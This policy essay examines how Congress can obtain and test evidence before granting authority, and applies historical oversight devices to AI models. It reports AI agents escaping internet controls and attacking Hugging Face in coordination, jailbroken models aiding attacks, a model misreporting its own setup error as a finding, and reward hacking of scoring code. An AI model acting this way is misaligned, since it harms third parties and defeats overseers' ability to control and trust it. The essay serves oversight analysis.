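A diligent senator in 2002 could have found the dissents in the estimate's footnotes. In 1964 the contrary evidence never left the NSA, so reading every available page would not have helped. Taking more time would have been the best protection. Johnson had ordered retaliatory air strikes before Congress voted, so defending the ships in the short term did not require Congress to pass a broad resolution within three days.

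### The Rumsfeld Commission

In the mid-1990s, Congress doubted a reassuring claim about the missile threat. US intelligence agencies judged in November 1995 that no country outside the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. According to the Congressional Record, President Bill Clinton relied on that assessment a month later when he vetoed a defence bill, partly because it required a national missile defence system. Many Republicans in Congress wanted the system and distrusted the estimate, so Congress ordered two outside reviews.

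Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led the first panel, which criticised parts of the estimate but upheld its main conclusion and rejected the charge that politics had shaped it (Cerniello, *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.*).

Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, chaired the second. Republican leaders in Congress nominated six of its nine members and Democrats nominated three. The commissioners had six months, access to classified data and hundreds of briefings. Richard Garwin, a physicist and one of the Democratic nominees, explains in *What we did* (1998) that they asked what a country would need in the 1990s to build a long-range missile, then looked for facts that supported or undercut the idea that someone was doing it. Garwin was impressed by how much countries such as North Korea and Iran could learn from each other and from published work.

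In July 1998, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States reported in its *Executive Summary of the Report* that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Soviet Scud missile could fly an intercontinental missile "within about five years" of deciding to. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. All nine members signed the report, including Garwin, who opposed the planned missile defence system.

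On 24 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that they were still confident they would get warning of such a missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. A week later, North Korea launched a rocket with three stages, one more than American intelligence had expected. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commission's judgment look correct.

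North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017, as Davenport reported in *North Korea's ICBM Presents 'Global Threat'* (2017). That was 19 years after the commission's report and about seven years after the period covered by the 1995 estimate ended. The reassuring estimate was right on the central question of when such a missile would appear.

It is harder to say whether the commission was wrong. Greg Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, looked back after five years without a test and concluded that it had misjudged either the countries' intentions or their speed. Thielmann had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had publicly dissented from the gloomier forecasts. Garwin had already answered this criticism in 1998 by saying that the commission had judged what countries could do if they tried hard enough and had not predicted that they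 would. That is a fair reading of the text, but if the forecast period starts with a secret decision, almost no passage of time can prove the forecast wrong. A legislator told that a rival "could" do something within five years of deciding to should ask which observations, by what date, would count against the claim.

The commission's influence extended well beyond its mandate, which covered the threat and not the response. On the day it reported, the chairman of the House National Security Committee said that its work showed the urgency of deploying missile defences. Thielmann argues that the report helped end the 1972 treaty limiting such defences and contributed to a large rise in spending on them. He adds that in their next estimate, in 1999, the agencies gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. They also began counting a missile as a threat from its first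 flight test, rather than from its entry into service. However, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later named the commission among several inquiries that had identified weaknesses in intelligence work before Iraq.

Supporters of missile defence can point out that North Korea did eventually build the missile, and that a defence takes years to develop. But the commission hadn't examined whether the planned system would work. Garwin thought an attacker could defeat it by hiding the warhead inside a large balloon. An AI bill can have the same gap. A model may be as dangerous as officials say, but the power they request may do little to reduce the danger.

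Outsiders led both the Gates and Rumsfeld reviews, but the reviews reached different conclusions about the same estimate. Independence therefore didn't resolve the disagreement, and members who wanted missile defence could cite the review they preferred. Doubt about the 1995 estimate contributed to the loss of a treaty and led to spending that Congress could revisit every year, whereas Congress could not undo the war that resulted from believing the 2002 estimate.

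### AI briefings and demonstrations in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on what their new models meant for cybersecurity, according to an Axios report relayed by A News. An aide said the discussions also touched on a White House memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese efforts to copy American models. Both companies had a commercial interest in what the staff heard, because they were offering their newest hacking models only to selected users and cheap copies would hurt their business. The committee therefore had reason to hear from others as well.

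In a separate demonstration, members saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a bombing or a school shooting. Representative August Pfluger afterward called it "very scary". It is harder to show in a committee room how much such models add to what a determined person could already find in a library or through a search engine.

Anthropic later gave the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, a closed-door demonstration of Mythos. The company told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and fixed the same flaw. Garbarino told Punchbowl News that it was "scary" and that Congress should act, but that he did not know what the answer was. He also said that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on with AI, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful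 AI model* (2026).

If Anthropic's demonstration was fair, Mythos can break into at least one banking system. The published account does not mention whether the system was a copy of a real bank's or a practice target, whether anyone was defending it, how long the attack took, or how many times Anthropic had tried it beforehand. In a proper test, testers choose the tasks and scoring in advance, run the model many times, and report failures as well as successes.

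A single successful demonstration doesn't show how often a model succeeds. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a company that tries 20 times in private has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show (1 − 0.9^20), and the audience would see the same thing if the model succeeded every time. Even a hand-picked success is a reason to worry, because a one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed. But a bank that relied on the same model to find flaws in its own systems would miss most of them. How much a demonstration should persuade a legislator therefore depends on whether the claim is about danger or usefulness.

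Garbarino could also have asked whether weaker models could complete the banking exercise, a comparison like the one Anthropic made after Amazon's jailbreak report. If last year's model could also have emptied the accounts, restricting Mythos alone would not protect banks from this kind of attack.

Anthropic's choice of exercise also served its own interests. By showing the attack and then the repair, it presented Mythos as both the danger and the remedy. That helps the case for tightly controlling who can use Mythos and for selling it to banks.

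### The August letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other firms' systems during tests. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. The OpenAI letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), contained 23 numbered questions and a request that the company release its logs of the Hugging Face incident.

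In several of their questions, members asked for information that a demonstration leaves out. They asked how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits. They also asked for the instructions and scoring incentives that the agents had received and, in the last question, what OpenAI still did not know.

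OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Rep. Greg Casar, but neither released its logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic also did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their containers. OpenAI pointed to its own publications and to assessments by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Casar (2026) objected that OpenAI had picked these investigators, given them six days of supervised access and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July.

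Even in that limited inquiry, outsiders who saw some of OpenAI's records described the incident in far more detail than the company had at first. By Casar's account, the published reports showed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued. The outsiders could not say whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which was one of the things the members most wanted to know.

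OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing raw logs, because they might expose unfixed software flaws or other companies' data. That objection is much weaker when a committee could read the logs in private. But the signatories didn't have a committee's backing, and members of the minority party can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Casar and 18 colleagues could only ask the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with the chief executives. On 2 September Casar set both companies a new deadline of 15 September, again with no penalty for missing it.

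A request from the majority carries more weight. On 3 August, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House's cybersecurity subcommittee, joined its senior Democrat in asking OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A briefing would still have let OpenAI choose what to present, unlike a subpoena for the logs.

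### Access to secrets and to expertise

Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, but their aides need security clearances. Before the Iraq vote, cleared aides were allowed to read the estimate, but a member whose own staff lacked clearance had to rely on committee staff or read it alone. The same problem arises with AI, where the aide who follows the subject most closely may be unable to attend a classified briefing. A clearance also does not give anyone a right to see a company's test results or logs, which may be confidential without being classified.

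Subpoenas can reach company records, but they are less reliable against the executive branch. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the Iraq estimate, it asked for the relevant briefs from the president's daily intelligence briefings. The White House refused, even though the president's own party ran the committee, so the committee could not fully determine what policymakers had heard.

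Members also have to understand the evidence they receive. Starting in the early 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment helped Congress do this, overseen by a board of members from both parties and both chambers. In 1988 the office warned of a significant probability that a space-based missile defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed that September, two months before the agencies issued their reassuring missile estimate.

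Garwin gives an example of what independent technical knowledge can uncover. In the 1980s, faster-burning enemy missiles could have defeated part of the Pentagon's planned missile defence system. The Pentagon's missile defence office maintained that an enemy would not build them because the loss of performance would be "unacceptable". A panel of physicists eventually got a candid analysis from the contractors, which showed that the loss was about 5% of the missile's payload.

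Congress can still turn to the Government Accountability Office, which set up a larger technology team in 2019, and to the Congressional Research Service. Critics of the old Office of Technology Assessment complained that its studies often took more than a year. That objection is stronger for AI, since developers may replace a model before such a study is finished. The staff are a better reason to revive the office than the studies. People who already knew the field could have gone with Garbarino to see Mythos and asked Anthropic how often the attack had failed.

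## Legal devices that make authority depend on proof

A legislature can't usually test a model itself, but it can write a law that lets an official act only after someone produces evidence. Whether such a law works depends on what starts the process, who has to act, and what happens if nobody does. Under the 2002 Iraq resolution, the president's own determination was enough. Congress has attached stricter conditions to foreign aid, sanctions relief, weapons purchases and surveillance, with mixed results.

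### Certification

The simplest device is certification, in which a named official states formally that a legal condition holds. Congress applied it to Pakistan in 1985, when many members suspected the country of building a nuclear bomb while accepting American aid. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) reports that the Pressler Amendment banned most economic and military aid unless the president made a certification every year, so the aid stopped if he did nothing. According to the wording Senator Larry Pressler quotes in a memoir extract published by Penguin India, the president had to tell two congressional leaders in writing that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

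Despite this strict default, presidents certified every year until 1989. The Reagan administration was using Pakistan to supply Afghan fighters against the Soviet army, and it cared more about that war than about Pakistan's nuclear programme. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) shows that by the summer of 1987 officials had information that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90%, which is bomb grade, although its ruler, General Zia, had accepted a limit of 5%. When an American envoy raised this, Zia replied that Washington would have to accept his word. Pakistani officials had already rejected independent verification as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

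None of this strictly ruled out a certification, because the condition used the word "possess", and a country with bomb-grade uranium can be very close to a weapon without possessing one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* notes that the president had to make one factual statement and one judgement, and argues that the wording favoured continued aid. The rule also gave officials a reason not to ask questions. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, they feared that if Pakistan told them the truth, they could no longer certify.

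Representative James Leach saw a related problem in the Solarz Amendment, which cut off aid to countries caught smuggling nuclear materials out of the United States. He said it put the administration under so much pressure that a national security waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial cut-off instead. An official who can choose only between full aid and none will look hard for a reason to continue the aid. A smaller penalty may be more effective because an official is more likely to impose it.

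The last certification, Bush's (1989) *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, signed on 5 October, repeats the two statutory statements in a single sentence and gives no evidence for either. A year later he declined to sign, and aid stopped with the new fiscal year, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. This was probably partly because Washington became honest once it no longer needed Pakistan, and partly because American officials had grown more worried about the nuclear programme in the meantime. The first explanation seems incomplete on its own, since Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, eight months before Bush's certification.

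The cut-off was still holding up Pakistan's order of 28 F-16 fighters five years later, Pressler told the Senate (Congressional Record, 1995). But it did not stop the nuclear programme, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then Congress had exempted most economic aid from the ban. It later let the president waive the rest with no time limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (1999).

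Congress tried certification again with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015. After an initial review period, the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was fully carrying out the nuclear deal, that it had not materially breached the deal, and that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. This time the default was weak, because a failure to certify did not restore sanctions. It only gave Congress a faster procedure for passing a bill to restore them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) explains.

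President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, certified twice in 2017 and then refused in October. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits, and he based his refusal on the clause about proportionate sanctions relief. Congress did not restore the sanctions, and Trump left the deal on his own authority in May 2018. His refusal fit his wish to end the deal, just as Reagan's and Bush's certifications had fit their wish to keep aid flowing. In both cases Congress learned much more about the president's policy than about the foreign country.

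A law that has the commerce secretary certify that an AI model is "safe" would have the same weakness, whether the secretary favoured or opposed deployment. Drafters could reduce it by separating the factual statement from the judgement and having someone with no stake in the decision sign the factual part.

### Testing before purchase

Congress has set a similar condition for weapons. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production (small early batches) until the weapon has completed operational testing, a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Computer modelling alone doesn't count, and the manufacturer's employees generally can't help conduct the test.

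The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official in the Pentagon, approves a weapon's test plan in writing and analyses the results. The director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees in Congress must receive the same report as the defence secretary, who can add comments but can't edit it. The Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until the committees have the report. Under another part of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president can remove the director but must send both houses of Congress the reasons.

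This is much better evidence than a president's signature, but the weapon doesn't have to pass. The Pentagon may buy a weapon that the director has called ineffective, as long as the committees have the report. It may also use a weapon in the field before the final production decision, and the director must then report "as soon as practicable." A separate rule requires live-fire tests of how well vehicles and other systems survive attack and how lethal munitions are. Under the live-fire provisions of the U.S. Code, the secretary can waive those tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the president can suspend the rule in wartime.

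The exemptions matter more for AI. A programme normally counts as major if the Pentagon expects to spend over $1 billion on research and testing or over $4.5 billion on procurement. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* excludes highly sensitive classified programmes, rapid prototyping and fielding, business systems, and software bought through a special pathway. Under that pathway, the Pentagon has to consider how to show within a year that the software works in operational use, and how to update it at least annually, according to the text on GovInfo. A frontier model could escape the testing rule for three separate reasons, since it is software, its developer has already paid for the training, and the military may want it for classified work. The director can designate additional programmes for oversight but has limited staff to oversee them.

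On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the director's office. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and he cut it to 30. By January 2026 it was back up to 45. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight.

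The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in areas they didn't know well. An interrupted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. According to GAO, the testing office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of that drop was harmless, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged programmes. But in February 2026 the testing office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition pathway, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years earlier, Congress had given the office $10.6 million specifically to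 oversee more programmes on that pathway.

GAO found a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is only partly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is also less likely to find faults. Hegseth could cut the office's staff without Congress changing the testing rule, because the rule does not set a minimum. An AI law would have the same gap if it named a testing office but let the department that the office checks decide how many staff it has.

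### Audits after the fact

Another device is the watchdog audit, such as GAO's report. A Senate committee requested that report in its own report accompanying the annual defence bill. The auditors began in January 2026, briefed committee staff in May and published on 30 June, 13 months after Hegseth's order. Audits are useful because the auditors answer to Congress and can interview the people doing the work.

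Auditors can't make the department act on their findings. Here GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for lawmakers, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of the faster programmes. Congress had separately told the testing office to report within 60 days on the effects of its reorganisation, and by May the office had missed the deadline. In a 12 August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the signatories told Hegseth that the department still had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts. An audit helps most when a decision depends on it, such as a vote on funding or on renewing a permission that is about to expire.

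### Report-and-wait periods

Under a report-and-wait rule, an official must tell the legislature what the executive plans to do and then wait a set time before acting. The Iran act began with this kind of rule. The president had to send Congress the agreement and an assessment of whether international inspectors could verify it, and he could not lift sanctions during the review. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Section by Section of Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act* puts the maximum wait at 52 days, with 30 days for Congress to act and the rest for the president to consider a resolution and for Congress to try to override a veto. If the agreement arrived between 10 July and 7 September, when members would be away for part of the time, the maximum rose to 82 days. It arrived in July, so Congress got the longer period.

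Under a waiting-period rule, the executive can go ahead if nobody acts before the period ends. The wait is useful only if members learn something during it and can still stop the plan. For example, the US president must normally notify Congress at least 30 days before a major arms sale, or 15 days for close allies, but can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It cited a threat from Iran, and in effect avoided the period Congress had set aside for examining such claims. Both houses voted to block some of the sales, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

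### Withheld funds

Congress can also approve money but forbid an agency to spend some or all of it until a condition is met. It did this in the 1980s with a planned American anti-satellite weapon. The air force could not spend money testing the weapon against an object in space until President Reagan certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. He certified in August 1985, and three weeks later the air force shot down an old American satellite. Congress then banned such tests for as long as the Soviets refrained from their own. The Pentagon cancelled the weapon in 1988.

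The first condition failed because Reagan could satisfy it by stating that he was acting in good faith. The second withheld the money unless a Soviet test took place, which American sensors could observe, so Reagan's word alone was not enough to meet it.

Withholding money is a natural way to control a weapon that costs billions, but it is less effective for AI. A private company doesn't need an appropriation to release a model, and government use can cost very little. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1. A legislature that wants to control government use of AI would have to forbid any spending or staff time on it, including under existing contracts. It would also have to choose the right budget, because withholding money from a testing office because its reports are late would probably delay them further.

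### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends an authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it. To keep the authority, the executive has to make its case again, possibly to a legislature that now has several years of evidence. In 2002 the Senate rejected Robert Byrd's proposal to add a sunset clause to the Iraq resolution.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had a sunset clause since 2008. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target, and this collection also picks up some Americans' messages. The authority was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026) and later to 12 June. Members could not agree on whether agencies should need a warrant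 to search the collected data for Americans' communications, and the section lapsed on that date.

The surveillance continued because Congress had written the sunset so that existing orders would stay in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The special court that supervises the programme had approved new yearlong certifications on 17 March, about a month before the original deadline. The Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute that works on civil liberties, says these cover the programme until March 2027. It also points out that the court settled a similar question in 2008, when it ruled against Yahoo, which had refused to comply during a brief gap between two surveillance laws.

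There is a good argument for a transition rule like this. Officials had warned that a lapse could disrupt intelligence gathering, and they say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, according to Michigan Public (2026). Most members can't check that figure or tell how much of the information the agencies could have got another way. Because collection continued, members could keep arguing about warrants without having to act on a guess about whether the warning was true. But the rule also removed most of the pressure a sunset is supposed to put on the executive, at least for the first nine months.

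Two Senate committee chairs went further six days before the lapse, urging the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Unless Congress acts, after March 2027 the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law, but on 18 November it was still unclear whether the annual defence bill would do so, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Privacy advocates complained that senior Democrats wanted to settle the matter before the newly elected members arrived, Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In early December, Congress had still not restored the lapsed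 law.

An AI statute could run into the same problem. If an agency can issue ten-year approvals under a two-year law, most of its approvals will outlast the law. The drafters have to decide whether approvals end with the statute, and a company that has built a business on an approval will want plenty of notice before it ends.

### Approval and disapproval

Until 1983 Congress could stop an official more easily, by using the legislative veto. Clauses in nearly 200 statutes let one house, both houses or sometimes a single committee cancel an executive decision without the president's signature.

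In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a law, which requires approval by both houses and presentation to the president. The case arose after an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision in December 1975 with a one-house veto. The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha, and its reasoning also barred vetoes by committees.

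Congress can still disapprove an executive action, but it now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Because the president usually supports the administration's actions, opponents usually need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto.

If the law requires approval instead, the president has to win a majority in each house. Either house can stop the action by voting no or by not voting. This is consistent with *Chadha* because an approval is an ordinary law that passes both houses and goes to the president.

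The Iran deal shows how much this choice matters. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote, two short of the 60 they needed. The next day, the House voted 269–162 against a resolution approving the deal. The deal took effect even though majorities in both houses had voted against it, or at least against letting it through unopposed. If the law had required Congress's approval, the deal's sanctions relief would have failed.

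However, an approval rule does not ensure that legislators are informed when they vote, as the war votes of 1964 and 2002 showed. Developers also release new models every few months, and if Congress had to vote on each one, it would either delay harmless products or approve models in batches without reading the evidence. Congress would do better to reserve approval votes for rare decisions that are hard to reverse, and to leave individual models to an agency under rules Congress writes.

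### Limits on delegating the decision

When Congress delegates power, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it, a requirement the Supreme Court set in 1928. The test is lenient. The court struck down two delegations for lack of guidance in 1935, then rejected every such challenge for the next 90 years, including one to a telephone subsidy fund in June 2025. An instruction to an agency to block models that pose a defined risk of mass casualties would very likely pass.

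Vague wording also makes an agency's authority easier to challenge in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An official who tries to build an AI licensing system out of an older statute, as the Commerce Department arguably did with export controls in June 2026, could lose on either ground. Courts do tend to give the executive more room on national security. If Congress wants an agency to stop unsafe models, it should say so in the statute and define "unsafe", because otherwise a judge may end up defining it.

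Congress also can't give the decision to its own staff. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the court ruled that the head of GAO could not carry out executive functions, because Congress can remove him. GAO can therefore audit an AI regulator but can't issue the licences. Private auditors can test models and recommend a decision. The court accepted a private company's role in running the telephone fund because the company remained subordinate to a federal agency, so an AI law that made a private auditor's verdict final would be much easier to challenge in court.

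### The devices compared

| Device | What triggers it | Who must act | If nobody acts | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, Pakistan | A new fiscal year | President | Aid stops | Presidents wanted the aid to continue and relied on narrow wording |
| Certification, Iran | Every 90 days | President | Congress gets a fast-track bill | The president refused on a point of judgement, and Congress did nothing |
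| Testing before purchase | A decision on full production | Independent test director | Full production waits | Exemptions, no pass mark, staff cuts |
| Report-and-wait | Notice of a planned action | Congress | The action goes ahead | An emergency declaration skipped the wait |
| Withheld funds | A spending condition | The official named in the law | The money stays locked | The president certified his own good faith |
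| Watchdog audit | A request from Congress | Auditors, then Congress | Nothing changes | The findings came 13 months after the cuts |
| Sunset clause | A set date | Congress | The authority ends | Existing orders outlived the law |
| Disapproval resolution | An executive action | Two-thirds of both houses, in practice | The action stands | The Iran deal survived majority opposition |
| Approval resolution | A request for authority | Majorities of both houses and the president | No authority | Congress approved wars on false claims |

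The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It applies testing, a waiting period and a sunset to a federal agency's use of a frontier model. It requires adequate tests but sets no pass mark, so Congress would have to use the waiting period to stop a model that did badly on them. Only days when both houses are sitting count toward the waiting period, so it can't run out during a recess. The clause has no emergency exception, though a real bill would probably need one. After the 2019 arms sales, it would be sensible to make any emergency permission expire within weeks.

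> (a) No federal agency may put a frontier model into operational use until the testing office has tested the version the agency will use, with its safeguards on, and has reported that the tests were adequate. The report shall describe what the tests did not cover, and the office shall send it unedited to the agency and to the committees named in this Act. (b) The agency may not begin that use until 15 days on which both houses sit have passed since the committees received the report. (c) This authority and every permission under it end two years after enactment, even if a permission states a later date.

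## What tests of an AI model can and cannot establish

A law can require "adequate" tests before deployment, as the Pentagon's rule does for weapons, but someone still has to work out what counts as adequate for an AI model. Testers start with a harm, choose tasks that stand in for it, try to get the model's best performance, score the results, and infer what would happen in real use. A mistake at any of these steps can invalidate the conclusion, and people who see only the final score often can't detect the mistake.

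### From a harm to a set of tasks

Suppose a committee wants to know whether a model would help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Testers first need to know which criminals, because a teenager and a professional gang start with different skills. They also need a point of comparison, such as what the same criminals could do with last year's model. A damage threshold like the one in the July FRONTIER Act sets how bad the outcome must be, but testers still have to make an assumption about the attacker.

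Testers cannot run the real attack, so they use proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. This may be easier than attacking a real hospital if nobody is defending the practice network, or harder because a real hospital has employees who can be careless with passwords.

Testers also tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason models do better on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a common score) than in actual jobs.

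*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems from specialists, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. That is strong evidence that it can do very hard calculations. But physicists also have to find questions worth asking and turn them into calculations, and problems with known, checkable answers don't test that ability. A legislator who hears "98% on research-level physics" could easily miss that the score covers only part of a physicist's work.

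A proxy can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum, so the next model would get the same score whether it was slightly better or far better. A law that tied a restriction to such a test would need harder tasks ready before any model got a perfect score.

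### Why a failure proves less than a success

A genuine success on a task proves that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave the model a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power. This makes elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, the hardest part of an evaluation for outsiders to judge.

Chandra and colleagues ran each model once with web access and once without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without the web but produced no valid answer with it, because it kept reaching its output limit. Anyone who saw only the second run would have concluded that the problem was too hard for Opus. The Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without the web but only 21 with it, mainly because a sign error early in a series of linked problems carried through to the later ones.

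Hong and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI came across a similar mistake when they tried to automate some of the group's work. They asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token budget, the amount of text they could process, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake, and a committee that received only the finding would be unlikely to notice.

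Elicitation also improves over time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a long task, so better models may not account for the whole increase. A claim that a model can't do something can become false when scaffolding improves, even if the model itself stays the same.

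If testers try hard to get a model to show a dangerous capability and fail, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger if they used several methods, allowed plenty of computing, trained the model further on the task, and showed that it could do easier versions in the same set-up. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold has little reason to test its model this hard. Testers who want to find danger have the opposite bias, but it does less damage because others can check a success by repeating it.

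A negative finding is most useful when it includes the effort behind it. The claim that a model cannot attack a hospital network is too broad. If testers instead report that four specialists with two weeks and $50,000 of computing could not get the model to do so, a legislator can compare those resources with a likely attacker's.

### Marking the answers

A test can understate a model's ability if the answer key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first thought GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several more of their physics problems. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer was right in every case. This kind of check starts from a disagreement between the expert and the model, so it can't catch a problem that both got wrong in the same way.

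Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues ran the full set of 50 problems only once for each model under each condition. Astra solved 49 with web access and Opus solved 46, while both solved 46 without it. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, 49 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. These results aren't enough to say with any confidence which model is better at physics.

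Companies' comparisons of AI models need checking because the scores may not cover the same tasks. OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that triggered a fallback model. Those nine tasks make up 7% of the test, which is larger than the 5.5-point gap between the models.

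A more serious problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about this behavior, their answers correctly described it as something users didn't want. Wang, Li and colleagues audited ten benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). Evaluators therefore need to check how a model succeeded on a test before treating the result as proof of an ability.

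Users often can't verify a benchmark themselves. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verifying one and judging three flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Too little information was public about the other four to reach a verdict.

### Measuring the cheating itself

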